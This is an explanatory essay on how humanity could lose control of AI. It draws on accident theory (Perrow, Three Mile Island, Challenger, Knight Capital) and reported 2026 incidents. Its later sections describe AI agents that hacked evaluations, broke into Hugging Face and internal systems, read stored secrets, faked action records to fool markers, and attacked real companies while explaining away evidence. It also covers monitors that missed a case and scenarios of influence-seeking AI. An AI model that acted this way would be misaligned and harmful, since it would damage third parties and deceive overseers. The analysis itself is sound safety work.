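A loss of control is active if AI systems work against oversight and passive if they don't, so an active one can happen without anyone intending it. The *International AI Safety Report* (2025) says that AI systems might undermine control because someone designed them to, or because technical problems caused behaviour that nobody intended.

The latest edition, the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, concentrates on active loss of control, but its chapter on human autonomy contains evidence of how passive loss of control might begin through over-reliance on AI. In one study, clinicians became about 6% worse at detecting tumours unaided after three months of working with AI support. In a randomised experiment with 2,784 people, participants were less likely to correct an AI's mistakes when doing so took extra effort, or when they already had a favourable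 view of AI.

Nobody in these studies decided to give up oversight, and the AI systems did not resist it. However, both results concern individuals doing particular tasks. Some researchers think such effects could weaken oversight in critical sectors or accumulate across society, but the report calls these possibilities highly speculative.

### The paperclip maximiser

The best-known story of a superintelligent machine going wrong is Bostrom's paperclip maximiser, a thought experiment from 2003. In a common version, a company gives a machine the sole goal of making as many paperclips as possible. Being more intelligent would help the machine make more paperclips, so it improves itself until it is superintelligent. By then it can predict that its owners would want it to stop, but stopping would mean fewer paperclips, so it prevents them from switching it off. It then turns the Earth, and more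 and more of space, into paperclip factories.

The machine's owners wanted paperclips but made a mistake about what to ask for, so this is an accident on their part. The machine still acts on purpose, in the sense that if people block one way of making paperclips, it looks for another. It can do this without being conscious or hating anyone.

The story gets a different label in each classification. Yampolskiy's matrix classes it as a mistake in design. Critch and Krueger would class it as unrecognised misalignment, provided the owners knew how powerful the machine was. Slattery and colleagues would class it as an intentional act by AI, and the *International AI Safety Report* would class it as an active loss of control. These labels don't contradict each other, because some describe the owners and others describe the machine.

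The classic story of an intelligence explosion already describes an accident. An event can be both, because "explosion" refers to how fast it happens and "accident" to whether people wanted it. The forum post *Proposal* recommends calling the risk from unaligned AI a type of accident risk. One commenter likes the idea, since nobody intends the catastrophe, but expects some safety researchers to object that "accident" suggests things are safe by default.

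The same mistake can cause harm without superintelligence. Critch and Krueger quote a 1960 example from the mathematician Norbert Wiener, in which a factory's owner programs it to make as many bottles as possible. By the time he learns that he should have stopped production six months earlier, the unsold bottles have bankrupted him. Both owners asked for as much as possible of something they wanted only in moderation. But the bottle factory never resists being stopped, and its owner could have stopped it any day if he had known what was happening.

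### Intent and speed

The table below sorts scenarios by what people intended and how long the loss of control might take. As with takeoffs, fast means months or less, and slow means years or decades.

| What people intended | Fast | Slow |
|---|---|---|
| Somebody wanted others to lose control | Yampolskiy's activists free an unsafe AI from a laboratory because they believe all intelligent beings should be free | In a risk that Slattery and colleagues describe, a state uses AI for surveillance and censorship, and its citizens lose the power to change it |
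| Somebody knew of the danger but did not want the outcome | Critch and Krueger's rival teams neglect safety in a race to build the most powerful system | Critch and Krueger's developers keep releasing work that could combine dangerously, much as countries keep emitting carbon |
| Nobody wanted or foresaw the outcome | Bostrom's paperclip maximiser improves itself and prevents its owners from stopping it | Critch and Krueger's automated companies outcompete human institutions until the economy no longer needs people |

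The placement by speed is approximate because these sources mostly give no dates. For example, dangerous algorithms might accumulate for years and then combine in an afternoon.

The surveillance state fits least well, because its rulers may keep control of the AI while everyone else loses it. Writers disagree about whether such outcomes are intentional. *The AI Risk Spectrum* (Grey and Segerie, 2025) includes concentration of power among risks that no single actor intends, and classes it as accumulative, meaning that it builds up gradually. Slattery and colleagues coded 35% of the risks in their category for concentrated power as intentional and 33% as unintentional.

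Whether a loss of control is intended is logically independent of how quickly it happens, because every combination of the two is a coherent scenario. For example, a loss of control that took a week could have been deliberate or accidental.

In practice, though, intent and speed are likely to be correlated, because a race between developers can make progress faster and mistakes more common. Critch and Krueger argue that racing teams are more likely to overlook how powerful and misaligned their systems are, and that security against leaks and theft is harder to set up in a hurry. Grey and Segerie expect most real cases to combine several causes, such as when competitive pressure leads a company to deploy a misaligned system too early.

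If a loss of control takes twenty years, people have time to notice it and warn others, so a loss that began in ignorance may continue as a risk that people knowingly accept, as happened with carbon emissions. A loss that takes six weeks leaves little time for this. Malicious plans are also harder to sustain over decades, because they need successors who share the same aim and opponents who fail to respond.

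*The AI Risk Repository* codes 52% of the risks from AI pursuing its own goals as intentional, compared with 13% of the risks from people losing their autonomy, which usually sound more gradual. Almost all the intent in the first figure belongs to the AI, so the figures are not evidence that the people involved are more likely to want a sudden loss of control than a gradual one. At most, they suggest that writers associate sudden losses of control with machines that act on purpose.

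The objection is probably right in practice, but it doesn't justify treating intent and speed as the same thing. If racing makes losses of control both faster and more often accidental, an agreement to slow the race could reduce the danger on both counts. It would do much less about an activist who wants to free an AI, or a government content to take twenty years.

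## How do complex systems fail when nobody intends it?

Some accidents happen even though nobody involved did anything seriously wrong. Perrow, in *Accidents, Normal*, starts from the fact that designs, equipment, procedures, operators and supplies can all fail. Engineers therefore add alarms, buffers and backups, which usually work. Occasionally, though, two or more small failures combine in a way that no designer foresaw and no training covered, and get past the safeguards. Perrow calls this a normal accident, or system accident, because the structure of the system makes it impossible to rule out, not because it is frequent.

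### Perrow's two conditions

A system is prone to normal accidents if it is interactively complex and tightly coupled. Interactive complexity means the parts can affect each other in ways people don't expect or can't see. It arises when subsystems share connections, when one control affects several things, or when operators know what is happening only through instruments. A chemical plant that uses waste heat from one stage to warm an earlier one is complex in this sense, while an assembly line is not, because a fault in the middle won't interact in unexpected ways with a fault near the end.

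In a tightly coupled system, one part's failure reaches others before anyone can step in. The system's steps can't be delayed and must happen in a fixed order, and there is little slack in staff or supplies. Designers must provide substitutes in advance, because people can't improvise them as they can in a loosely coupled system.

Neither condition is enough by itself. A dam is tightly coupled, but people can understand why it failed even if they can't prevent the flood. A university is full of unexpected interactions, but it can replace a missing teacher or reverse a bad decision.

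A system that is both complex and tightly coupled is also hard to manage. Tight coupling favours central control, since there is no time for discussion and only the people at the top can see the whole system. But only the operators on the spot can make sense of small, odd failures, so complexity favours local control. Perrow doubts that an organisation can have both. He concludes that trying harder won't make the most dangerous systems safe, and that people should redesign them, shrink them or give them up.

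### Three Mile Island

Perrow developed the theory after the accident at Three Mile Island, a nuclear power station in Pennsylvania, on 28 March 1979. At about four in the morning, the pumps that fed water to the steam generators stopped, probably because water had leaked into the air system that worked some valves. The same leak had occurred at least twice before. Without feedwater, the steam generators could not carry heat away from the reactor, and pressure rose in its cooling system. A relief valve opened to let steam out, and the reactor shut itself down within seconds. The fuel still needed cooling because it gave off about 6% of its earlier heat.

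Up to then, the reactor had responded as its designers intended. But emergency pumps had started while valves on their pipes were closed, and a maintenance tag covered one of the two lights that would have shown this. The relief valve should have closed after 13 seconds but stuck open. The operators thought it had shut because a light in the control room showed that the power holding it open had gone off.

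At Three Mile Island, cooling water escaped through a stuck-open relief valve for more than two hours. No instrument measured the water covering the core, according to the *Backgrounder on the Three Mile Island Accident* from the NRC, which regulates American nuclear power. The operators judged it from the water level in the pressuriser, a tank connected to the reactor. But as the pressure fell, water in the reactor boiled, and the steam pushed water into the pressuriser, so its level rose while the reactor was emptying.

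The operators had been trained not to let the pressuriser fill up, because they could then lose control of the pressure. Emergency water had begun to pour in automatically at about 1,000 gallons a minute. So they followed their training and cut the flow to less than 100, which uncovered the core.

The crew had trouble using the evidence that might have corrected them. About a hundred alarms went off within minutes, and one operator later said he "would have liked to have thrown away the alarm panel". The pipe below the relief valve was very hot, but the crew discounted the reading because a small leak had kept the pipe warm for some time. Someone finally closed a backup valve at 6:22. Perrow credits the idea to a person who had just arrived, although witnesses disagreed about whose it was. More than half the core melted, but the NRC reports that the small release of radioactivity had no detectable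 effect on anyone's health.

Perrow counts four failures in all, three of which had happened before. The staff could easily have handled any one of them separately.

The findings of the President's Commission make the accident look more avoidable. Relief valves had stuck open nine times before at plants from the same manufacturer, which had not told its customers. In September 1977, a rising water level in the pressuriser had misled operators in the same way at another of these plants, Davis-Besse. That reactor was running at only 9% power, and operators closed its backup valve after about 20 minutes. An engineer at the manufacturer then warned that operators needed clearer instructions, thirteen months before Three Mile Island, but nobody passed the warning on. Perrow accepts that the plant's owners hadn't tried very hard to prevent accidents, but thinks one would eventually have happened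 even if they had, which a single accident can't establish.

### Organisations that rarely fail

Partly in reply to Perrow, Todd La Porte, Gene Rochlin, Karlene Roberts and others studied aircraft carriers, nuclear plants and electricity grids that had avoided serious accidents. *Robust Artificial Intelligence and Robust Human Organizations* (Dietterich, 2018) summarises what these "high-reliability organisations" have in common. They treat a quiet period as a sign that they aren't looking hard enough, and they study near misses. They keep people with different expertise so that somebody will question the obvious explanation. A small group always watches how the whole system is behaving, and teams practise responding to surprises. Anyone may raise an alarm and halt operations.

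This is also their answer to Perrow's dilemma about control. *Understanding and Avoiding AI Failures* (Williams and Yampolskiy, 2021) describes how such organisations leave decisions to the people on the spot but train everyone in the same goals and habits. A sailor on the flight deck can stop a landing without asking an admiral, because both already agree on when to stop one.

In 1993 the political scientist Scott Sagan tested the two theories against accidents and near misses in the American nuclear weapons system. If high-reliability theory applied anywhere, it should have applied there, because the stakes were so high. According to Perrow, Sagan found the theory inadequate. Training was ineffective, and the organisations often failed to learn from accidents or drew the wrong lessons, because each was protecting its own interests. Sagan later argued that backups and safety devices can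 do more harm than good.

Perrow is a party to this dispute, and a defender of high-reliability theory could count it as a success that none of the near misses led to an accidental nuclear war. Sagan's cases are good evidence that careful organisations come closer to disaster than their records suggest, but weaker evidence that disaster must follow.

Perrow's theory is also hard to refute. An accident at a complex, tightly coupled plant seems to confirm it, but forty safe years don't count against it, since an accident could still happen. If investigators find a gross error, the accident becomes an ordinary component failure, which the theory doesn't claim to explain. Perrow puts Chernobyl, Bhopal and the Challenger space shuttle in this category. Williams and Yampolskiy quote other researchers' remark that "inevitability is immaterial for practical purposes". If the risk of an accident is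 one in 10,000 a year, an accident is certain at a plant that runs for ever, but the chance of one in forty years is 0.4%.

A short record without accidents is also weak evidence that a system is safe. According to *Book Review*, a set of course notes on Perrow's 1984 book, the industry had less than 35 reactor-years of experience with plants as large as Three Mile Island when the accident happened. Even 35 reactor-years without an accident would be compatible, at the usual 95% confidence level, with an accident risk of about 8% a year per reactor.

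A comparative version of the theory is easier to test and is the one worth relying on. It predicts that more complex and more tightly coupled plants have more system accidents than similar plants that are simpler or more loosely coupled, without claiming that accidents are inevitable. Perrow cites a study of chemical plants that measured both properties and supported the prediction.

### Slow drift

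On the night of 27 January 1986, engineers at Morton Thiokol argued against launching Challenger the next morning. The forecast was below freezing, and they feared that the rubber seals in the booster rockets would fail. They were overruled, and the shuttle broke apart 73 seconds into its flight, killing all seven people on board.

The sociologist Diane Vaughan studied how NASA decided to launch the space shuttle Challenger. Engineers had seen hot gas erode the seals on earlier flights and had openly recorded it. Because each shuttle returned safely, they gradually came to see the erosion as acceptable. Vaughan called this the normalization of deviance, in which an organisation starts to treat a breach of its safety norms as normal because nothing has yet gone wrong. On this account, the managers sincerely believed the launch was safe and were not knowingly risking lives to keep to a schedule.

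Their mistake is an easy one to make. Each success makes the next launch easier to approve, but people can't tell a safe rocket from a very dangerous one after only a couple of dozen successful flights. A rocket with a one in 25 chance of being lost on each flight would still complete 24 flights in a row about 38% of the time.

Sidney Dekker, a safety researcher, described how organisations under competitive pressure move towards the edge of safe operation in small steps, each making the next easier to justify. There may be no single decision that an inspector could point to as the mistake.

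Barkett, Graham and colleagues (2026), in *The Normalization of Deviance in AI Development*, draw four mechanisms from this literature:

1. Production pressure makes safety checks look like obstacles. Before Challenger, the people urging delay had to prove that the launch was unsafe, when NASA should have had to prove that it was safe.
2. False assurance from prior success treats the absence of disaster as evidence of safety.
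3. Structural secrecy keeps information from the people who need it, simply because work is divided between departments. Nobody has to hide anything. At Three Mile Island, staff handled small anomalies with informal workarounds and often didn't report them.
4. Erosion of independent oversight happens as regulators come to trust the companies they regulate.

Their example of the fourth is the Boeing 737 MAX. To compete with Airbus, Boeing fitted larger engines to an old design, then added software that pushed the nose down to compensate for the change in handling. Over time, Boeing gave the software more authority and let it depend on a single sensor. Boeing's own employees did much of the certification work on behalf of the regulator, and the regulator's managers overruled engineers who objected. In 2018 and 2019, two aircraft crashed after the software responded to faulty sensor data.

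Perrow's and Vaughan's accounts are more compatible than their labels suggest. Drift introduces many small faults into a system, and complexity and coupling determine what happens when some of them interact. Williams and Yampolskiy describe a further link, which Scott Snook called "practical drift". Staff replace written procedures with shortcuts that work well enough on ordinary days, and then can no longer coordinate when an emergency requires it. A high-reliability organisation may therefore be reliable for years and then lose what made it so.

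Barkett and colleagues acknowledge a serious weakness in the evidence for drift. They chose three disasters that investigators had documented unusually well, so the cases show how drift works but not how often it ends in disaster. Organisations that drift and then correct themselves seldom get a public inquiry. Perrow makes a similar complaint about accident investigators, who blame conditions A and B without checking how many plants had both and ran safely. A review of 33 studies found normalized deviance in every industry it covered. This shows that it is common, which could mean that it usually does little harm.

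Barkett and colleagues argue that all four mechanisms now operate in AI companies, but they accept that the same facts also fit companies that are learning as they go. They suggest checking whether changes to the companies' safety policies follow new safety findings or competitors' releases. This check would be more informative than another historical analogy, and the policies are already public.

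### Two failures at machine speed

In some financial market failures, computers caused the damage and officials could reconstruct it almost to the second. In the Flash Crash of 6 May 2010, American share prices collapsed and recovered within minutes. The main indices were already down more than 4% that day when they suddenly fell another 5–6%, according to *May 6, 2010 Market Event Findings*, a report by the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which regulates American stock markets, and the futures regulator. The crash briefly erased $1 trillion in market value, according to CNNMoney's *Trading program sparked May 'flash crash'* (2010).

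At 2:32 that afternoon, a mutual-fund company had started to sell 75,000 E-Minis, futures contracts that track the S&P 500 share index, worth about $4.1 billion. Its program aimed to sell at 9% of recent trading volume. *Positive Feedback and the Flash Crash* (2010) explains that the first sales raised the volume, so the program sold faster, which raised the volume again. High volume normally suggests plenty of buyers, but high-frequency trading firms were largely passing contracts among themselves. FOW's *Big E-Mini trade on a bad day caused flash crash, say regulators* gives the official figure of 27,000 contracts traded in 14 seconds near the end. In the statement *Crash Cart* (2010), Chilton, a commissioner at the futures regulator, adds that traders who worked across several markets spread the shock to other markets within minutes.

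At 2:45:28, an automatic safeguard broke the loop by pausing trading in the E-Mini for five seconds. According to CME Group (2010), which owns the exchange, the pause gave people time to enter, change or cancel orders. Buyers came back and prices steadied. The selling program had fed the fall, but the fall ended without anyone switching it off. The program ran until 2:51, when prices were already rising. A second crisis, in individual shares, began at about the time of the pause. FOW's *US plan to prevent another Flash Crash* reports that an official advisory committee thought the pause had worked well but might be too short if there were major news. Euromoney's *Securities trading* found that some people in the business doubted the official account of the cause, so the program's role is less certain than the value of the pause.

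The SEC's *In the Matter of Knight Capital Americas LLC* (2013) traces the 45-minute failure at Knight Capital, a large American broker, on 1 August 2012 to a series of small oversights over nine years. In 2003 Knight stopped using a piece of trading code called Power Peg but left it on its servers. In 2005 it moved the counter that signalled to this code when an order was complete, and didn't test the code again. In July 2012 it installed new software that reused Power Peg's on-switch. A technician missed one of the eight servers during the installation, and nobody checked the work.

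When the market opened, 212 customer orders reached the eighth server and triggered the old code. The code had no working counter, so it kept sending orders after the customer orders had been filled. Knight made 4 million trades in 154 stocks and lost over $460 million, or about $10 million a minute.

Before the market opened, Knight's system sent staff 97 e-mails that mentioned Power Peg. These could have served as a warning, but they weren't designed as alerts, and people didn't generally read them. Once the trouble began, the staff, like the operators at Three Mile Island, responded sensibly to a problem they had misdiagnosed. They removed the new software from the seven servers where it worked, which activated the old code there too.

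Knight's failure resembled a runaway process because nothing in the program limited it and it moved faster than people could diagnose it, though it had no feedback loop like the one that drove the Flash Crash. The account that collected the unwanted shares had a $2 million limit, but Knight had not connected the limit to the system that sent orders, so nothing stopped the orders automatically. The losses stopped growing only after the firm stopped the orders itself. The SEC thought that a second person checking the installation could have prevented the failure. It fined Knight $12 million in what it called its first case under the rule on such safeguards (SEC, 2013).

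### The arithmetic of cascades

Suppose that each failure in a system causes R others on average. (R has nothing to do with r, the returns to research effort.) One failure leads to R more, those lead to R² more, and so on. If R is below 1, the expected total is:

1 + R + R² + R³ + … = 1/(1 − R)

| R | Expected number of failures |
|---|---|
| 0.5 | 2 |
| 0.9 | 10 |
| 0.99 | 100 |
| 1 or more | no finite number |

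If each failure causes an average of one or more further failures, a cascade can spread until there are no parts left to fail. The same threshold separated a growing reaction from a dying one in Fermi's uranium pile.

The selling program in the Flash Crash sold 9% of recent trading volume. If each contract it sold changed hands ten times, the program would respond by selling another 0.9 of a contract, so R would be 0.9. With eleven changes of hands, R would be 0.99. With twelve, it would be 1.08, and sales would keep growing until the program had sold all 75,000 contracts. The real market was messier, but the example shows how a rule can be harmless on one day and cause runaway selling on another without anybody changing it.

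The danger is hard to see from ordinary incidents. Suppose the number of further failures each failure causes follows a Poisson distribution, the usual model for independent chance events, with an average of R. Even when R is 0.99, half of all cascades end after one or two failures and about three-quarters end within ten, but a few very large ones raise the average to 100. When R is only 0.5, the typical cascade is a single failure. A manager who mostly sees one or two failures at a time could be running either system.

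Drift can therefore raise R for years with little noticeable effect. Suppose cost-cutting removes a little slack every year, and R climbs from 0.5 by 0.1 a year. Although each cut is the same size, the expected total rises from 2 to 2.5, 3.3, 5 and then 10 over the first four years, and in the fifth year it has no limit.

The formula assumes that a cascade starts in one place. Sienicki and Sienicki (2026), in *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?*, point out that if important institutions depend on the same AI models, their failures may be correlated. If R is 0.9 and a shared fault breaks 50 institutions at once, the expected total is 500 failures, compared with 10 if the cascade starts with one. Backups that run on the same model help little.

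R also changes during a cascade. A pause or a firebreak lowers it, and so does the damage itself, because more of the parts a failure could reach have already failed. In a large system with random connections, a cascade that takes off with a starting R of 2 breaks about 80% of the parts and then stops. Many real systems are also less tightly coupled than they look. Perrow thought the date change in 2000 might set off a chain of computer failures, but the ones that occurred stayed isolated. He credited widespread repairs, but also concluded that the world was less tightly coupled than many had thought.

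In these failures, danger builds up slowly and the collapse can be very fast. At Knight, the danger built up over nine years and the collapse took 45 minutes. Each step of a cascade or a self-improvement loop can drive the next, but a cascade damages or depletes the system it runs through. It leaves fewer working parts, less money or less cooling water than before, and nothing better at producing the next step. Knight's old code, for example, was no better at trading after 4 million trades than after the first.

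## Have AI systems already escaped control by accident?

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. *How OpenAI Lost Control of an AI Model* (Booth, 2026) reports that observers called it the first real case of the loss of control that researchers had long worried about. Anthropic then searched its own test records and found four smaller break-ins.

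Nobody at either company chose these outcomes, so any loss of control was accidental. But unlike Knight Capital's trading code, the systems were pursuing a goal, so each case could be a system accident in Perrow's sense, goal-directed behavior by the models, or both. It also matters how people regained control and whether any AI improved itself.

### The break-in at Hugging Face

OpenAI launched tens of thousands of agents in ExploitGym, a test of how well models can find and exploit weaknesses in software, and meant each agent to work alone. Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026) report in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* that about 1,200 of them found one another on an improvised message board and exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files in under a week. About 700 joined the attack. Roughly 95% of the agents involved were copies of an unreleased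 research model, and the rest were copies of the publicly available GPT-5.6 Sol.

The agents were trying to cheat on the test. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) explains that none of the company's models had solved 198 of the 898 tasks, and these made up 93% of the tasks discussed on the board. Most of the agents had already worked out the answers by forbidden means, but they expected a marker to check their methods. They broke into Hugging Face mainly to look for clues about this check. OpenAI's version of the test had no such check, so the attack could not have raised their scores.

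Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that the agents ran their own code on 41 of Hugging Face's servers and downloaded four private code repositories. They also broke into OpenAI's internal systems, where they could read 956 stored secrets.

### Why nobody connected the signs

OpenAI had several chances to discover the problem earlier:

| Date | Sign | Response |
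|---|---|---|
| Late May | An internal team sees an agent using a message board, and agents reaching the internet without permission | The leaders who handle the July outage don't know about the board |
| 27 June | A security alert leads staff to agents using the board | On-call staff decide that the test can continue |
| 4–5 July | Heavy traffic from agents crashes an internal service | A security team rebuilds the service, which also wipes the board, and testing resumes |
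| 16 July | Hugging Face announces an attack by AI agents but doesn't know whose they are | OpenAI doesn't link the attack to its own tests until 20 July |
| 19 July | Another alert flags unusual activity inside OpenAI | OpenAI investigates and starts stopping the test runs |

Each team dealt with the part of the problem it could see. The team that rebuilt the service in July was fixing an outage and a security hole, and it cleared the message board without realising what the board meant. The agents had a new board by 8 July and entered Hugging Face on 11 July, eight days before the alert that exposed them.

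This is a clear case of what Barkett and colleagues call structural secrecy, since nobody hid anything. The decision on 27 June looks more like normalization of deviance, because staff saw that rules had been broken and let the work continue. But one decision isn't enough to show that standards drifted gradually.

### Accident, intent or both?

OpenAI names four behaviours that contributed to the incident. The agents engaged in reward hacking, earning passing scores by exploiting flaws in how the work was marked. They also persisted at tasks that seemed impossible, communicated without permission, and adopted goals from one another. OpenAI found that it had sometimes rewarded similar cheating during training, and admits that it hadn't applied its usual safeguards to these tests.

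Several of these faults were ordinary but combined in a way nobody had planned for, as in a system accident. The agents were supposed to be separate but shared an internal service, the kind of hidden connection Perrow warned about. The coupling was looser than in his typical cases, though, because OpenAI could have paused the tests at any time and had several weeks to do so.

The agents were also searching for faults they could combine, whereas in Perrow's accidents, such as Three Mile Island, faults combine by chance. A combination that engineers could reasonably dismiss as a freak event becomes likely when thousands of agents are looking for it. If each of 20,000 agents had an independent 1 in 10,000 chance of finding a particular dangerous combination, there would be an 86% chance that at least one would find it. That agent could then share it with the others on a message board.

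Many of the agents recognised in their written reasoning that the attack was outside their task. Wijk and colleagues found that more than 90% of the 533 agents active on the board at the height of the attack joined in anyway. A few refused on ethical grounds. One agent paused because it had no authority to touch a real company's systems, then went ahead after another posted "GO".

### How it ended

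OpenAI and Hugging Face regained control partly by luck. Early on 12 July, many of the agents stopped at once, including the ones coordinating the attack. OpenAI didn't yet know about the break-in, and Wijk and colleagues think an unexpected external process probably ended the runs. Hugging Face locked out the remaining agents the next day, but other agents kept working their way into OpenAI's infrastructure until 19 July, when they gained administrator access to a research cluster. OpenAI then stopped the tests and quarantined the research model's weights, the numbers that make up a trained model.

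Hindustan Times' *‘Significant loss of control’* quotes the computer scientist Stuart Russell as saying that OpenAI lost control of "a big chunk" of its computing infrastructure. This is a slight overstatement, because OpenAI could stop the agents once it knew what they were doing, just as Wiener's factory owner could stop production once he knew the bottles weren't selling.

It might not have stayed that easy. The agents could read secrets that included credentials for OpenAI's security monitoring. In about 7% of the transcripts that Wijk and colleagues examined, the agents had also faked records of their actions. These were small experiments, apparently meant to deceive an automatic marker, but human investigators rely on the same records.

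No agent trained a better model or changed its own weights, so there was no recursive self-improvement. But the group became more capable, because agents shared tools, divided up the work and left notes for successors with larger computing budgets. After most of the first group had stopped, other agents found the board and adopted some of the group's methods. This growth in capability distinguishes the incident from a blackout or a market crash. However, the gains consisted of notes, tools and stolen access, which people could delete or revoke.

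Wijk and colleagues warn that they may have overestimated how well the agents coordinated. They had too many transcripts to read themselves and relied heavily on GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models involved in the attack, to analyse them.

### Anthropic's four incidents

Anthropic's incidents began with a simpler mistake. Its models were taking security tests in which they had to break into a fictional company's computers and retrieve a hidden piece of information. The instructions said that everything was simulated and that there was no internet access. In fact, a misconfiguration by Anthropic and an outside testing firm had left the connection open. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) describes the first three cases, and the company disclosed the fourth in September:

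- Claude Opus 4.7 attacked a real company that shared its name with the fictional target. In all four runs it recognised that the company was real, and in none did it stop for that reason.
- Claude Mythos 5 published a malicious package in a public software repository. Fifteen real systems ran it, and the model used credentials from one of them to enter a security company's database.
- An internal research model scanned about 9,000 targets and broke into one company's application. It stopped when it concluded that the target was real.
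- An early version of Claude Opus 4.6 broke into outside systems in January after it had been unable to abort its task.

In July, Anthropic judged the first three cases to be closer to operational failures than alignment failures, because the models seemed to believe they were in a simulation. It withdrew that judgement after a longer investigation. It now says that the models pursued the task recklessly and showed biased reasoning by discounting evidence that their surroundings were real.

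The evidence is strongest for Mythos 5. Early in its run, the model noted that publishing the package on the real internet would be a real attack. It then rejected this possibility, partly because the computers' clocks showed the year 2026, which it took as proof that the scene was staged. When Anthropic showed the same evidence piece by piece to other copies of the model, they were much more likely to judge that it came from a real system. Anthropic also reran parts of the test with clearer signs that the environment was real. The model acknowledged possible harm more often but acted much as before, and stopped only when the evidence was unambiguous.

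The operators at Three Mile Island also explained away a warning when they attributed the hot pipe to an old leak. But they were trying to keep the reactor safe and had misunderstood its condition. Mythos 5's misreading happened to permit exactly what it needed to do to finish its task, and its behaviour barely changed unless the evidence was unambiguous.

These incidents fit Perrow's theory less well than the one at OpenAI. A simple check of the internet connection would have exposed the main fault, so they look more like component failures that goal-directed conduct then made much worse. Anthropic found no self-improvement, no coordination between models and no attempt by a model to copy itself elsewhere.

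There was no struggle for control because nobody knew there was anything to stop. The runs lasted between 10 and 34 hours. The repository's security systems removed the malicious package after about an hour, and the two victims that Anthropic had reached by late July hadn't noticed the intrusions. Anthropic halted its security tests on 23 July but didn't find the January incident until August. The research model stopped its attack on its own, which was the most encouraging outcome, but it usually continued when Anthropic reran that test from various points.

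### Cheating that spreads

The agents at OpenAI influenced one another, but an incident can't show how much difference this made. *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking* (Vaid, 2026) tested the effect of such influence in 17 experiments with 20,111 agents. Each agent received a programming problem with one faulty test, which correct code would always fail. The instructions forbade cheating and told the agent to report a task it couldn't complete.

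When agents worked alone, 7% cheated. In teams that shared a record of submitted code, 33% cheated in the first round, while the record was still empty. Vaid traced the difference to one sentence telling the teams that code would be accepted if it passed the visible tests. Once the record showed a teammate's accepted cheat, 94% of the agents who saw it cheated too, compared with 4% of those who saw only honest work.

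An AI reviewer rejected all but one of 172 cheats, but 34% of the agents that then saw the cheat in the record still cheated. Warnings from honest teammates worked much better if they came early. After a warning, 20% of agents copied an unlabeled cheat, but 82% copied one that the system had already accepted. The agent at OpenAI that went ahead on another agent's "GO" also treated a signal from its surroundings as permission.

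Vaid also planted a single cheater in networks of 256 agents, each of which could see the work of six neighbours. When honest agents stayed silent, the share cheating on one problem rose from 11% to 30% in three rounds. The planted cheater can't have caused all of this, because only six agents could see its work at first, and about 21 of the 191 agents that were free to choose were cheating at the start. Some probably started because they saw honest neighbours fail, which raised cheating from 0% to 14% in a separate experiment. On a second problem, nobody in the networks cheated.

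This is close to a small system accident. A faulty test, an automatic label and a shared record did little harm separately but a lot together, although the agents were also pursuing the goal of passing. The models' weights never changed, so there was no self-improvement. Vaid controlled the experiments throughout. They show that people could limit the spread by warning agents early or reversing an acceptance.

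The results may not apply to all models or kinds of work. About four-fifths of the agents were copies of one OpenAI model, all the tasks were programming problems, and Vaid planted the first cheat in most experiments. Claude Opus 5.5 reported the faulty test in all 84 cases where it could see an accepted cheat. Even so, a developer who had tested the main model only by itself would have badly underestimated how often it cheats in a team.

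### A warning shot or a failure of safeguards?

Engadget's *OpenAI details the failures that led to Hugging Face breach* argues that the incident was a failure of safeguards and doesn't mean rogue agents are about to take over, because the research model had limited protections. OpenAI's own tests support this. The instructions and software around its public models cut the tendency to compromise infrastructure more than a hundredfold. Its current monitoring of models' reasoning would have alerted staff more than a day before the break-in. Anthropic likewise believes proper isolation would have prevented its incidents.

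This explains well what went wrong in July, but it is reassuring about the future only if safeguards keep working on more capable models. When Anthropic tested new monitors on its incidents, those that read the model's reasoning missed the Mythos 5 case because they also accepted the model's argument that it was in a simulation. And even if the rate of break-ins per agent falls a hundredfold, a company that runs a hundred times as many agents will have just as many break-ins.

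OpenAI calls the incident a "warning shot". Ajeya Cotra, one of the outside investigators, agrees in Planned Obsolescence and adds that it might be the last. The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root-cause investigations* reports that METR has documented 44 incidents in which agents from major developers defied their users' intentions, broke out of tests or faked results.

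The incidents justify a limited version of this warning. Current models will sometimes break into real systems without being told to, if they are stuck on a task and nothing stops them. None of the evidence shows a model seeking lasting power, and the agents at OpenAI were trying to get a passing mark. IBTimes UK's *Rogue AI Agents Spark Cyber Fears* reports a much stronger warning from Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, who said in September that a similar but more capable swarm could take over the entire internet within 6 to 12 months. July's incident supports this forecast about future models only if abilities keep growing faster than defences.

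Fear of rogue AI can also mislead investigators. When outages hit Microsoft, JPMorgan Chase and American air traffic in November, the US Homeland Security Secretary repeated a suggestion that AI might be responsible. Investigations pointed instead to a network-capacity problem, a software bug and the installation of a router.

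## Can humanity lose control gradually, without an explosion?

OpenAI stopped the agents that broke into Hugging Face once it knew what they were doing. Several writers describe a slower loss of control, in which people may understand much of what is happening for years and still fail to reverse it. None of these accounts depends on an intelligence explosion, but they differ on what goes wrong and how advanced the AI has to be.

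### Systems that pursue what people can measure

*What failure looks like* (Christiano, 2019) distinguishes goals that are easy to measure from goals that are not. A campaigner who wants Bob to vote for Alice can try many ways of persuading him and keep whatever works. Helping Bob decide whether Alice deserves his vote is much harder, because no quick test shows whether he chose well. Machine learning can run trial and error on an enormous scale, so it will probably improve persuasion much faster than it improves this kind of help.

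Reported crime can differ from actual crime in a similar way. A police force might use AI to reduce complaints, and at first it might do so by preventing more crime. But hiding failures and discouraging complaints also lower the number, and a system that searches widely enough will find those methods. For a while, people would notice such problems and choose better measures. Eventually the systems would become too complicated for people to correct unaided, so people would rely on more AI, which would again be optimizing for something measurable. Meanwhile, many people would be getting richer, and any country that slowed down would fall behind. Experts would disagree about whether anything was wrong, and there might never be a moment when everyone agreed that something was.

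Christiano also worries about AI systems that seek influence. Developers keep the systems that score well in training, which gives a system that wants influence a good reason to score well. Favouring systems that seem trustworthy may not help, because seeming trustworthy then becomes the best way to gain influence. Christiano doesn't claim to know how common such systems would be. These systems would behave well for as long as it helped them gain influence, and people would give them more and more work. Good behaviour would stop being useful to them once people depended so heavily on automation that society could not recover if much of it failed at once.

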